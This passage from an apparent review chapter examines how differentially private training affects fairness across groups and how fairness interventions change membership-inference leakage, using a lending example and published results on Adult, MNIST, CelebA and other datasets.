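| Adult | Men | 30,527 | 76.1 | 68.7 | 7.4 |
| | Women | 14,695 | 91.2 | 88.4 | 2.8 |
| Dutch census | Men | 30,273 | 80.1 | 64.8 | 15.3 |
| | Women | 30,147 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 4.7 |

In the Adult data, men were the majority and lost more from private training than women did. In the Dutch data, the sexes were almost equal in number, but men lost more than three times as much as women. This reversed the gap between them, taking men from 2.7 points ahead of women to 8 points behind.

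In all three datasets, the group that lost more had the larger average gradients under DP-SGD. Xu and his co-authors explain this with a bound on the error in each group's average gradient. For simplicity, they treat gradients as single numbers and use Laplace noise. If group $k$ has $b_k$ records in the batch and one step has a privacy budget of $\varepsilon$, the expected error is at most

$$\frac{1}{b_k}\cdot\frac{C}{\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{b_k}\sum_{i}\max(0,\,|g_i|-C).$$

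The first term comes from the noise and is larger for small groups, while the second comes from clipping and is larger for groups with large gradients. In the batch of 100 borrowers, with $\varepsilon=1$ for the step, the majority's bound is about 0.01, all of it from noise. The minority's is 3.1, with 3 of it from clipping. Small groups often have large gradients too, because the model learns them slowly and keeps making mistakes on them. But a large group can also have large gradients if its data are harder to fit, as men's apparently were in the census records.

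Xu and colleagues address this by giving each group its own clipping limit, which rises with the share of the group's gradients that exceed a base limit. In the example, the minority's limit would rise to 11 and its gradients would not be clipped. However, the noise must scale with the highest limit, so it would also grow elevenfold. The method also needs the group label of every training record, which a bank often can't collect.

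### Splitting the loss into clipping and noise

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, put the two causes into one formula. They measure harm by excessive risk, the extra loss that a group suffers on average because training was private:

$$R_a=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde\theta;D_a)\big]-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*;D_a).$$

Here $D_a$ is the group's data, $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss, $\tilde\theta$ is the private model and $\theta^*$ is the best model without privacy. The expectation is over the random noise. Private training is fair in this sense if every group has the same excessive risk.

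For one step of DP-SGD, the extra loss is approximately the sum of a clipping term and a noise term:

$$R_a^{\text{clip}}=\eta\,\langle g_a,\,g-\bar g\rangle+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\bar g_B^{\top}H_a\bar g_B]-\mathbb{E}[g_B^{\top}H_a g_B]\Big),\qquad R_a^{\text{noise}}=\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\text{Tr}(H_a)\,C^2\sigma^2.$$

Here $g_a$ is the group's average gradient, $g$ and $\bar g$ are the average gradients over everyone before and after clipping, and $g_B$ and $\bar g_B$ are the same averages for one batch. The Hessian matrix $H_a$ measures how sharply the group's loss curves as the parameters change, and its trace, $\text{Tr}(H_a)$, adds up the curvature over all directions. In this formula $\sigma$ refers to noise in the averaged gradient.

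The main part of the clipping term, $\eta\langle g_a, g-\bar g\rangle$, measures how much clipping reduces the part of the step that helps group $a$. Suppose that the 90 majority gradients all point in one direction and the 10 minority gradients point at right angles to them, and that clipping changes the average gradient from $(0.45, 0.40)$ to $(0.45, 0.10)$. The minority's own average gradient is $(0, 4)$, so the term is $4\times 0.30=1.2$ times the learning rate for the minority and zero for the majority.

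The noise term depends on curvature because randomly moving the parameters raises the loss most where it curves sharply. For a simple linear classifier, a person's contribution to the curvature is proportional to $\lVert X\rVert^2\left(1-\sum_k f_k^2\right)$, where $X$ is the person's input data and $f_k$ is the probability the model assigns to outcome $k$. The term in brackets is 0.5 for an applicant whom the model gives a 50% chance of repaying and about 0.02 for one whom it gives a 99% chance. Noise therefore raises the loss about 25 times as much for the borderline applicant, if their inputs are the same size. Doubling the size of the inputs quadruples this increase and doubles the gradient's norm, which makes clipping more likely. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, these factors mattered more than a group's share of the data.

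This analysis concerns loss, which can rise without any lending decision changing. Tran and colleagues also derive a condition that guarantees clipping will harm one group more than another, but it is very hard to meet. In the example, the minority's gradients would need a norm of about 38, although the calculation above shows that the entire first-order increase in loss already falls on the minority at a norm of 4. The condition also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

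### Errors in direction

Clipping can change both the length and the direction of a step. Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that the change of direction causes most of the harm. In the example, the combined step points 42 degrees away from the direction that best serves the majority before clipping, and only 13 degrees away afterwards. A larger learning rate could make up for a step that is too short, but not for one that mostly serves the majority. The error also builds up if the same group's gradients exceed the limit at every step.

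To test this, the team trained two models without noise on a version of MNIST with few 8s. One model's gradients had only the errors in length that clipping causes, and the other's had only the errors in direction.

| | Digit 2 | Digit 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in length only | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Errors in direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% |

The proposed remedy multiplies every gradient in the batch by the same factor, $C/Z$, where $Z$ is a ceiling that few gradients exceed. It clips any that do, and uses a noisy count to adjust $Z$ during training. With $Z=4$, the example's combined step would keep its original direction but be only a third as long as after ordinary clipping, with the same amount of noise.

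Even with this disadvantage, the method worked better than clipping on four datasets. On the 8s, accuracy was 84.3% with the ordinary model and 26.3% with DP-SGD. Separate limits for each group raised it to 59.3%, and the common factor raised it to 65.5%. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, the team classified gender and compared accuracy for people with and without glasses. DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 15.7 points for people with glasses and 9.3 points for others. With the common factor, the losses were 5.2 and 1.6 points. The method needs no group labels, so a bank that can't collect data on ethnicity could still use it.

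These results are good evidence that errors in direction are worse than errors in length. They don't show that direction matters more than noise, because the test that separated the two kinds of error included no noise. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, accuracy on the 8s fell 4 points with clipping alone and another 16 when noise was added.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Three teams used DP-SGD to train models on versions of MNIST in which about 1% of the images were 8s, with privacy budgets between 5.9 and 6.6. Their models classified 77%, 25% and 26% of the 8s correctly. All three teams found that accuracy fell far more for the 8s than for the 2s, but the size of the drop evidently depends on choices such as tuning.

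### When unfairness is unavoidable and when it fades

Better algorithms can reduce the disparity, but there may be a limit. In 2019, Cummings and colleagues showed that exact equal opportunity is impossible under differential privacy with $\delta=0$. This result matters little in practice because, as Fioretto and colleagues explain, approximate fairness remains possible.

*How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) proves a stronger result that applies to every possible private algorithm. It concerns populations with a long tail, which have a few common types of people and many rare types with only a handful of records each. The theorem assumes that the correct label for one type gives no information about the labels for the others.

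The core of the argument is short. Suppose a rare type has $s$ records, all with the same label, and that "repays" and "defaults" were equally likely beforehand. Switching all $s$ labels can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{s\varepsilon}$, leaving $\delta$ aside. If $s$ is no more than $\ln 2/\varepsilon$, that factor is at most 2. Let $w_1$ be the chance that the model is wrong about this type when its members repay, and $w_0$ the chance when they default. The model predicts "repays" with probability $1-w_1$ in one case and $w_0$ in the other, so

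$$1-w_1\le 2w_0,\qquad\text{and likewise}\qquad 1-w_0\le 2w_1.$$

Adding the two gives $w_0+w_1\ge 2/3$, so the model is wrong at least a third of the time on average. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, this applies to types with up to six records. (Sanyal and colleagues' own lemma allows for $\delta$ and guarantees an error rate of more than one sixth in this case.)

Common types have enough records to avoid this limit, so overall accuracy can stay high even when accuracy in the tail is low. For budgets below 1.11, Sanyal and colleagues consider private algorithms that make no mistakes on any type seen more than once. They prove that in some populations, such an algorithm has an overall error rate of at most 2.5% but an error rate in the tail at least 50 percentage points higher. The tail in those populations therefore holds no more than 5% of people.

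Privacy causes only part of that gap. If the rare types average one record each, about 37% of them have no record and another 37% have exactly one. Any algorithm can do no better than guess about a type missing from its training data, and private training extends this problem to types with only one or a few records.

If the privacy budget is strict enough, the model also fails on the common types, and the gap closes because everyone gets poor predictions. On image and law-school data, the team found that models with very small budgets were roughly equally inaccurate across types. Once models reached 75–80% accuracy, tighter privacy widened the gap. Rarity alone did not fully explain the gap, however. When the team divided CelebA into types using a different set of 11 attributes, with a similar spread of sizes, private training no longer hurt the rare types much more than the rest.

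Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, reach a more hopeful result. They prove that the fairness of a private model approaches that of its ordinary counterpart as the dataset grows. Their reasoning has three parts:

- A prediction can change only if privacy noise moves the model by more than a certain amount, which depends on the model's margin for that person (how far the score of the right answer is from its nearest rival).
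- Two models that are close together therefore give similar predictions to most people, and their group rates are similar too.
- The distance between the private and ordinary models is limited. One record's influence on the best model falls in proportion to the number of records $n$, and noise spread over $p$ parameters has a total length that grows with $\sqrt p$.

Together these give

$$\big|F_k(\text{private})-F_k(\text{ordinary})\big|\le\chi_k\cdot\frac{K\sqrt{p}}{\mu\,n\,\varepsilon},$$

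where $F_k$ is the fairness measure for group $k$, and $\chi_k$ is large if the model has small margins for many people. The number $\mu$ measures how firmly the loss singles out one best model, and $K$ collects the remaining constants. With DP-SGD the same rate holds up to logarithmic factors.

The bound on how much private training can change the fairness measures scales as $\sqrt{p}/n$, so doubling the data halves it. (Yao and Juarez give the rate as $\sqrt{p/n}$, under which halving the bound would take four times the data.) Mangold and colleagues calculated the bound for logistic regression at $\varepsilon=1$. It was about 10 points with 182,339 training images from CelebA and below 0.3 points with 1.5 million US census records. If everything else stayed as in CelebA, a bank with 10,000 borrowers would get a bound of well over 100 points, which is too large to rule out any change.

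The bound also implies that if the ordinary model is unfair, a private version trained on enough data will be about equally unfair.

Both theorems can be true because they assume the data grows in different ways. Mangold and colleagues keep the groups and the model fixed, so every group gains records as $n$ rises. In Sanyal and colleagues' setting, the number of rare types grows with the dataset, so each type still has only about one record however large the dataset becomes.

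Mangold and colleagues' bound still holds in the long-tailed setting, but it stops being informative. A model that must learn each type separately needs about one parameter per type, so $p$ grows with $n$. That growth alone would not be a problem, because $\sqrt{p}/n$ would still shrink, but the margins shrink too. In a logistic regression with one parameter per type and a fixed penalty on large parameters, the margin for a type seen once is roughly proportional to $1/n$, so $\chi_k$ grows with $n$ and cancels the benefit of more data.

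The hopeful result applies when a bank with hundreds of thousands of borrowers and a simple model compares women with men. Sanyal and colleagues' result is the better guide for applicants with an unusual combination of age, job and place of birth.

### A theory for neural networks

Mangold and colleagues' bound requires a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't meet that condition. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse a small neural network directly, but use very simplified data. The data has two classes, each with a common feature and a rare one. Every example consists of two patches, one containing a feature and the other containing random noise.

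Their central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio, $\mathcal{F}=\lVert u\rVert/\sigma_n$, the strength of a feature divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise. For a subgroup that makes up a share $\gamma$ of the data, the part of the test-loss bound that comes from privacy is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda\,\gamma\,\mathcal{F}},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a clipping factor that is smaller for stronger features. If 90% of a class has the common feature and 10% has a rare feature of equal strength, the privacy term is nine times as large for the rare part. Private training can thus harm unusual members of a class even when the class as a whole is large.

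Longer training does not solve the problem, because for a fixed privacy budget the noise per step must grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the privacy term grows at the same rate. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had already found in practice that more training used up the budget without closing the gap on the 8s. Xu and Chen also prove that pre-training on public data does not necessarily help if its features differ from those of the private data.

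A higher upper bound for one subgroup doesn't prove that its loss is higher. Xu and Chen therefore add a lower bound on the expected loss, whose privacy term is proportional to $1/(\gamma\mathcal{F}^2)$. This bound also suggests a higher loss for that subgroup, but both bounds contain unspecified constants, so they can't be used to predict the size of the gap in a real model. They also assume that the features don't overlap and that the privacy noise is weaker than every feature. The second assumption excludes the faintest features, which the noise presumably harms most.

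### Which conditions are necessary

Yao and Juarez reviewed 20 studies to determine which of the proposed causes are necessary or sufficient for private training to widen disparities. They conclude that noise is necessary, and that a small dataset and unequal distances from the decision boundary (the line between approval and refusal) probably are too. They find that clipping, the choice of model and group imbalance are not necessary. They infer that a small dataset and unequal distances are together likely to be sufficient.

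A small dataset and unequal distances from the decision boundary can each be necessary for private training to widen the accuracy gap between groups without being sufficient together. A bank could have few borrowers and groups at unequal distances from the boundary but choose such a large $\varepsilon$ that the noise changes no decisions. The gap can even shrink when all the necessary conditions are present. Suppose the ordinary model is right about 90% of group A, whose members are mostly far from the boundary, and about 50% of group B, whose members are close to it. Noise that flips group B's predictions at random leaves its accuracy at 50%, because as many wrong answers become right as right answers become wrong. If group A's accuracy falls to 85%, the gap narrows from 40 points to 35.

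The claims of necessity hold up unevenly:

Any procedure that learns from the data needs randomness to guarantee privacy, but the harm to some groups can occur without added noise. In Esipova and colleagues' test without noise, errors in the gradient's direction alone left the 8s almost 13 points behind the 2s.

Yao and Juarez are right that clipping isn't necessary for disparities to arise. Output perturbation, which adds noise to the parameters of a finished model, involves no clipping and can still produce them, as can a method called PATE.

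Yao and Juarez reason that noise should affect two groups equally if they are equally far from the decision boundary. But by Tran and colleagues' formula, noise affects two groups with equally confident predictions differently if one has larger inputs. Yao and Juarez's claim is more plausible if distance means the margin relative to the size of the inputs, as in Mangold and colleagues' bound.

The evidence on dataset size comes mainly from theorems in which the groups stay fixed while the data grow. The disparity that Sanyal and colleagues describe persists even as the dataset becomes infinitely large. It seems to require a small number of records per type of person, which can occur even in a very large dataset.

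Private training can affect groups unequally even when they are about the same size. Men lost more than women in the nearly balanced Dutch data, and Esipova and colleagues found that DP-SGD widened the gap between the sexes in a version of Adult with 14,000 men and 14,000 women. Imbalance can still contribute to disparity. In Xu and Chen's bound, a group's share of the data is multiplied by the strength of its features, so a bank that balanced its training records would remove one source of disparity but not the other.

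## How fairness methods change what a model leaks

Suppose the bank finds a gap between groups and corrects it by reweighing its records or training under a fairness constraint. The corrected model uses some borrowers' records differently from the original, so it may leak more or less about them, and the change can differ between groups. Researchers therefore often run membership inference attacks separately on four subgroups, one for each combination of group and true outcome.

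### Why small groups are easier to expose

A model behaves differently on a record if it was trained on that record, and membership inference attacks exploit this difference. The difference tends to be larger for small groups, where each record is a larger share of the group's training data.

A simple lending model that ignores everything about applicants except their group shows the effect. It scores each group by the logarithm of its odds of repayment (past repayers divided by past defaulters). In the earlier example, group A had 50 repayers and 50 defaulters, and group B had 20 and 80. Leaving one repayer out of the training data lowers group B's score by $\ln(20/19)\approx 0.051$ and group A's by $\ln(50/49)\approx 0.020$. In general, removing one record from a subgroup of $n$ records, such as group B's repayers, changes the score by about $1/n$.

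Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, extend this reasoning to models with many parameters. They use influence functions, a standard approximation of how a trained model changes when one record is left out. Removing record $i$ moves the parameters by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$, where $n$ is now the total number of training records, $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on that record, and $H$ is the average curvature of the loss. High curvature holds the parameters in place. The average is made up of each group's own curvature, weighted by its share of the data:

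$$H=\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}H_g.$$

If the parameters that matter for group $g$ depend almost entirely on that group's records, only the term $\frac{n_g}{n}H_g$ holds them in place. The total $n$ then cancels, and the model's score $s_i$ on the record changes by

$$|\Delta_i|\approx\frac{1}{n_g}\left|\nabla s_i^{\top}H_g^{-1}\nabla\ell_i\right|.$$

The argument assumes a smooth model such as logistic regression, small changes, and groups that the model treats almost separately. Suleymanov and colleagues say the last assumption holds if the groups have different kinds of inputs, if the model has separate parameters for each group, or if each group's own records shape the decision boundary near it. But different inputs are not enough on their own. Even if incomes differ greatly between groups, a logistic regression with a single weight for income sets that weight using everybody's records, so one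 record's influence on it shrinks as the whole dataset grows. Decision trees aren't smooth, but similar reasoning applies to them more directly. A tree sorts records into "leaves" and bases each prediction on the records in one leaf, so a borrower in a leaf of five records has a large influence on that leaf's predictions.

The formula also contains the gradient, which is large for records that the model fits badly. An unusual person in a large group can therefore be exposed too. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained sets of 200 small classifiers on chest X-ray features from existing image models, using 15,000 patients from each of two collections. Patients with many findings, rare findings or unusual images tended to be easier to expose. How strongly the features reflected a patient's sex, race or age made almost no difference. In another audit of medical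 images, Knolle and colleagues found that some groups were over-represented among the most exposed patients. According to Askari and Golnari, group size explained part of this.

Truex, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability*, compared attacks on individual photographs and concluded that models are more likely to overfit minorities. Overfitting a group makes both predictions worse for its new members and its training records easier to identify.

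### How a correction can raise or lower the signal

Reweighing gives each repayer in group B a weight of 1.75, but in the simple model this doesn't make those borrowers 1.75 times as exposed. If the weights stay fixed, leaving out one repayer reduces the weighted total from 35 to 33.25, and the score still changes by $\ln(20/19)$. In practice, the bank would also recalculate the weights without that borrower. Reweighing gives both groups the overall odds of repayment, 70 to 130, so the score then changes by only $\ln(70/69)\approx 0.014$, because the borrower is now one of 70 repayers instead of one of 20.

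In larger models, giving a small group more weight can increase or decrease leakage. According to Suleymanov and colleagues, a larger weight multiplies a record's influence but also increases the curvature that limits it. If the extra weight helps the model learn a real pattern in the group, the gradients shrink and the records become harder to identify. But if the group is too small or varied for the model to find a pattern, the model can reduce its training error only by memorising individuals. A constraint that requires equal error rates on the training data encourages such memorisation.

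Some fairness corrections have little effect on leakage. Askari and Golnari removed the information about sex, race and age that a linear model could extract from the X-ray features. With one image model, this cut the gap in underdiagnosis (calling a sick patient healthy) between patients under 40 and the largest age group from 16.7 to 5.4 points. The AUC of the membership attack barely changed, from 0.698 to 0.700. The choice of classifier affected leakage much more. With another image model, the attack AUC was 0.694 for a linear classifier and 0.907 for a larger network trained for 30 passes over the data, although the two classifiers diagnosed new patients about equally well.

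### Constraints that led to memorisation

*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2020) found that fairness constraints usually increased leakage. Its first experiments used neural networks and 2,500 artificial records. A fifth of the records belonged to a minority, and a tenth of those had the unfavourable outcome. This smallest subgroup had about 25 training records.

The constrained networks had to satisfy equalized odds on the training data. For comparison, Chang and Shokri also corrected ordinary networks with Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method. They used the simple loss attack, with a separate threshold for each subgroup. (All figures are percentages, and 50% is chance for the attack.)

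| People with the unfavourable outcome | Ordinary network | Fairness constraint | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority: training accuracy | 52.2 | 80.1 | 48.4 |
| Minority: accuracy on new people | 39.1 | 49.2 | 41.0 |
| Minority: attack accuracy | 63.9 | 68.8 | 55.0 |
| Majority: training accuracy | 85.6 | 80.2 | 48.4 |
| Majority: accuracy on new people | 84.7 | 79.2 | 47.9 |
| Majority: attack accuracy | 52.1 | 52.1 | 50.7 |

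The constraint raised the minority's accuracy by 28 points on the training data but by 10 points on new people, so much of the improvement was memorisation. It closed the accuracy gap between the two subgroups on the training data but left a gap of 30 points on new people.

The attack figures for the minority are probably inflated, because Chang and Shokri tuned each threshold on the same records they used to measure accuracy. If they chose a new threshold for each network, an attack with random scores would appear about 58% accurate on 25 members and 25 non-members. Askari and Golnari checked for this kind of error by also assigning membership at random. The increase is probably real, because attack accuracy on the smallest subgroup also rose, from 52.9% to 60.8%, with a single threshold for everyone, which is much less affected by chance.

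On real data, Chang and Shokri tested only decision trees, using five versions of three datasets. Attack accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 subgroups. The largest increase, from 71.1% to 81.8%, was in a law-school dataset, for the 2.7% of records that belonged to white people with the unfavourable outcome. Tree size had a larger effect. For the same subgroup, attack accuracy against ordinary trees was 56.1% with a maximum depth of 5 and 87.4% with a maximum depth of 15.

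A bank's marketing records, with age as the protected attribute, show how size and outcome combine:

| Customers | Share of data | Accuracy on new people | Attack on ordinary tree | Attack on constrained tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or over, unfavourable | 85.2% | 94.5% | 51.6% | 52.1% |
| Under 25, unfavourable | 2.2% | 88.5% | 54.5% | 57.4% |
| 25 or over, favourable | 12.0% | 53.3% | 61.1% | 64.4% |
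| Under 25, favourable | 0.7% | 56.1% | 64.5% | 70.7% |

Among customers with the same outcome, the younger ones were fewer and more exposed. This was typical of the five versions, in which eight pairs of subgroups had the same outcome but differed in both size and exposure, and the smaller subgroup was more exposed in seven of them. But older customers with the favourable outcome were easier to expose than younger customers with the unfavourable outcome, even though the older group was more than five times as large. The trees predicted the favourable outcome badly, and that mattered more than the number of records.

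It isn't clear how much of the increase in leakage came from the fairness constraint. In Chang and Shokri's overall figures for COMPAS, the constrained trees had higher training accuracy than the unconstrained ones (78.7% against 72.4%), which could increase leakage regardless of fairness. But Chang and Shokri's subgroup accuracies, weighted by size, imply about 79% for both kinds of tree.

### An attacker who sees both models

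In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with neural networks that classify faces. In their main test, they trained the networks to recognise smiles using images of celebrities, 90% of them of one sex. They then reduced the gap between the sexes with a method that interpolates between the groups during training.

Attack accuracy fell from 59.8% on the original networks to 53.2% on the fairer ones. LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 0.6% to 0.2%. Resampling, reweighting, adversarial training and fairness constraints also made the standard attack less accurate. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the models' lower confidence on most of the training data, which made people in that data harder to distinguish from people outside it.

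The two studies may be compatible. Chang and Shokri found the largest increases in small subgroups, while Tian and colleagues' main figures average over everyone. An average can fall while a minority becomes more exposed. In a hypothetical case where attack accuracy fell from 60% to 52% for a 90% majority and rose from 58% to 65% for the minority, the average would fall from 59.8% to 53.3%, almost exactly the reported change.

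Tian and colleagues also found that an attacker can learn more by comparing the original model with the fairer one than from the fairer one alone, because the correction shifts predictions differently for people in the training data than for everyone else. An attacker could make this comparison if, for example, they had saved some of the old lending model's predictions before the bank replaced it.

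An attacker with both models reached 60.6% accuracy, only slightly better than the 59.8% possible with the original model alone. Comparing the models was more useful for identifying a few people with high confidence. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 1.2% of members, twice as many as an attack on the original model. On two other sets of faces, it nearly doubled the share of members found.

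The simplest defence is to never release the original model's predictions. Companies can't always do this, because they may discover the unfairness only after the model is in use. Tian and colleagues also suggest rounding the scores or training with DP-SGD. At $\varepsilon=0.85$, DP-SGD reduced the accuracy of the comparison to 53.4%.

### Five interventions, subgroup by subgroup

Suleymanov and colleagues tested more kinds of intervention and reported results for each subgroup. They ran three attacks on decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and neural networks. They used ten versions of six real datasets, plus artificial records like Chang and Shokri's, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

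| Intervention | How it works | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights each combination of group and outcome | Small reductions |
| Synthetic records | Balances outcomes between groups with artificial data | Reductions on some datasets |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters inputs to weaken their link with the group | Inconsistent |
| Exponentiated gradient | Enforces a fairness constraint during training | Largest reductions on forests, poor results on trees and networks |
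| Calibrated equalized odds | Adjusts the finished model's predictions | Near chance, with large losses of accuracy |

Chang and Shokri used the exponentiated gradient method for their constraints. Its poor results on single trees and networks fit their findings, but its results on forests show that the same constraint can reduce leakage in a different kind of model.

Smaller subgroups were generally more exposed whichever intervention the team used. Two of the three attacks chose thresholds on the same records they scored, which can overstate attack success on small samples, so this may again explain part of the pattern. The third attack, LiRA, doesn't choose thresholds this way, and it gave similar patterns.

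According to Suleymanov and colleagues, the interventions changed overall accuracy by at most 1–3%, but changed subgroup accuracy by up to 33%. The 33% figure seems to come from minority members with the unfavourable outcome in the artificial data. In one test, reweighing raised a decision tree's accuracy on this group from 20% to 54%, but in the tests for the other two attacks, it raised accuracy by only two points. The dataset contains only about 50 people in this group, so chance could explain much of the difference.

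On real data, the largest change in the published accuracies for decision trees was smaller but still serious. Adding synthetic records lowered accuracy from 58% to 35% for bank customers under 25 who had the favourable outcome. Post-processing caused much larger changes, so neither this figure nor the figures of 1–3% and 33% can include it.

### Adding differential privacy

The team then repeated the tests with differentially private models. The random forests had privacy budgets of 1, 10 and 50 (and 3 and 5 in some tests), and the neural networks were trained by DP-SGD with a budget of 8. On the real datasets, most attacks fell to within two points of chance, whichever fairness intervention the team had used.

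Accuracy changed very unevenly across subgroups. The table shows the change in percentage points when private forests replaced ordinary ones, without any fairness intervention. An asterisk means the private forest classified fewer than 5% of the subgroup correctly.

| Dataset | Disadvantaged group, unfavourable outcome | Advantaged group, unfavourable outcome | Disadvantaged group, favourable outcome | Advantaged group, favourable outcome |
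|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing (age) | +14.0 | +3.4 | −55.5* | −42.6* |
| COMPAS (race) | +11.6 | +9.5 | −34.8 | −28.1 |
| MEPS health survey (race) | +3.3 | +6.5 | −31.7* | −38.5* |
| Artificial data | −23.8 | +6.1 | +3.9 | −4.0 |

(The published table doesn't give the privacy budget for these figures.)

Suleymanov and colleagues write that "privileged" subgroups lost the most accuracy. By their own definitions, however, accuracy on the real data collapsed for people whose true outcome was favourable, in both the advantaged and the disadvantaged group, and rose for people whose true outcome was unfavourable. This would happen if the private forests predicted the unfavourable outcome for almost everyone.

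Such a model can still look accurate overall, because 87% of customers in Chang and Shokri's version of the bank data have the unfavourable outcome. The artificial data also suggest that private models default to predicting the more common outcome. In those data, 90% of the minority have the favourable outcome, and the minority members for whom accuracy fell were those with the unfavourable one.

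The neural networks behave the same way, but less obviously. On the law-school data, DP-SGD appeared to do no harm, changing accuracy by 0.00 points in every subgroup, because the networks predicted the favourable outcome for nearly everyone with or without it. Even the ordinary networks were right about fewer than 5% of people with the unfavourable outcome.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the privacy results. On COMPAS, attack success against white defendants with the unfavourable outcome stayed above the near-chance range at $\varepsilon=3$ but fell within it at $\varepsilon=5$, where the protection is weaker, so some of the differences are probably noise. The stated privacy budgets also cover only the training step. Reweighing calculates its weights from the original records, so adding one person slightly changes the weights of others, and a complete guarantee would have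 to account for that.

The same privacy budget can also leave groups unequally exposed, because it only sets an upper bound on leakage. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, measured this on MNIST by treating each digit as a group and comparing the attacker's advantage (twice the attack's accuracy, minus 100%). The most and least exposed digits differed by 4.92 points with ordinary training and 3.54 points with DP-SGD.

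Yang and colleagues gave each record its own threshold, based on its behaviour across 400 models. Two older attacks that share thresholds between records showed smaller differences and no benefit from DP-SGD. The team also found that groups with larger gradients were more exposed. Large gradients are one reason some groups lose more accuracy under DP-SGD, so the same people may get both weaker protection in practice and worse predictions.

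### Gaps that close because everyone is served worse

The collapse in accuracy can make a model look fairer. In the bank data, the ordinary forest correctly identified between 55% and 61% of younger customers with the favourable outcome, and between 42% and 48% of older ones. These ranges follow from the losses in the table and final accuracies below 5%. The equal opportunity difference was therefore between about 8 and 18 points. With the private forest, it was under 5 points because the model missed nearly everyone with the favourable outcome in both groups.

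*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for equality achieved by making better-served groups worse off, which does not directly help the group that was behind. Suleymanov and colleagues note that many of the fairness gains under differential privacy come from an overall loss of performance.

Levelling down can also happen without differential privacy. In Chang and Shokri's experiment, post-processing cut the gap between the two subgroups on new people from 46 points to 7, mostly because the majority lost 37 points while the minority gained 2. Attack accuracy on the minority fell from 63.9% to 55.0%, so the correction seemed to improve both fairness and privacy.

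Suleymanov and colleagues' post-processing results on similar artificial data are more extreme:

| Decision tree's accuracy on new people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minority, unfavourable outcome | 34% | 5% |
| Majority, unfavourable outcome | 88% | 5% |
| Minority, favourable outcome | 93% | 95% |
| Majority, favourable outcome | 87% | 95% |

After the correction, the model satisfied equalized odds to the nearest percentage point. It did so by predicting the favourable outcome 95% of the time, regardless of the true outcome. Overall accuracy, weighted by subgroup size, fell from about 87% to 57%.

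Privacy can improve for the same reason, as it does for the model that refuses every applicant. A bank that published only the fairness gap and the attack's accuracy would report improvements in both for a model that had almost stopped distinguishing between applicants.

A smaller gap is therefore ambiguous even when the model still works. Askari and Golnari's correction reduced the underdiagnosis gap for younger patients by 11 points and lowered diagnostic AUC by only about 0.02. The gap could have shrunk by that much because doctors using the model missed fewer sick young patients or because they missed more sick older ones.

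## How changed features and synthetic data affect both

A bank can also change the information its model receives by recoding borrowers' details, making them coarser, or replacing real borrowers' records with artificial ones. Such changes affect both fairness and privacy, because neither the model nor anyone trying to learn about a borrower can use a detail that the bank has removed.

### What a representation can hide

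A representation is the set of numbers that a model uses in place of a person's original data. A part of the model called the encoder might turn an applicant's income, job and address into eight numbers, $Z$, from which a classifier predicts repayment. If $Z$ contains no information about the applicant's group, the classifier will approve both groups at the same rate, and nobody can tell the applicant's group from $Z$ alone.

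A single quantity limits both the unfairness and the leak. Let $D$ be the largest difference between the groups in the probability that $Z$ falls in any set of values $S$:

$$D=\max_S\big|\Pr(Z\in S\mid G=A)-\Pr(Z\in S\mid G=B)\big|.$$

A classifier approves everyone whose $Z$ falls in some set, so its statistical parity difference is at most $D$. Someone guessing the group from $Z$ has a balanced accuracy of at most 50% plus half of $D$. If the best possible guesser had a balanced accuracy of 55%, no classifier using $Z$ could have a statistical parity difference above 10 points.

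Hiding the group can also remove information that the model needs to assess a small group accurately. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants with short credit histories in group A would repay, and 16 of 20 in group B, many of whom have recently moved to the country. A model that can't tell the groups apart would refuse all 120 applicants because only 46 of them would repay, while a model that can would approve the 20 in group B.

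Hiding a person's group does not hide whether their record was in the training data. In Askari and Golnari's X-ray test, the membership attack was about as accurate after group information was removed as before. Differential privacy does not hide the group either. An encoder that uses no training data has $\varepsilon=0$, even if it copies the applicant's group into $Z$.

### Training a fair encoder privately

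*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proposes LAFTR, a method that trains an encoder together with a classifier and an adversary. The adversary learns to predict the group from $Z$, while the encoder learns to make that prediction hard and keep the classifier accurate. Other companies could then train ordinary classifiers on the encoded data and get reasonably fair results. The method can't guarantee a small $D$, because a stronger model may predict the group better than the adversary did.

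In *Differentially Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Eponeshnikov, Bakhtadze and colleagues (2024) trained LAFTR with DP-SGD on Adult, German Credit and CelebA, with sex and age as protected attributes. With suitable tuning, the private representations were at least as fair as the non-private ones, but training became less stable.

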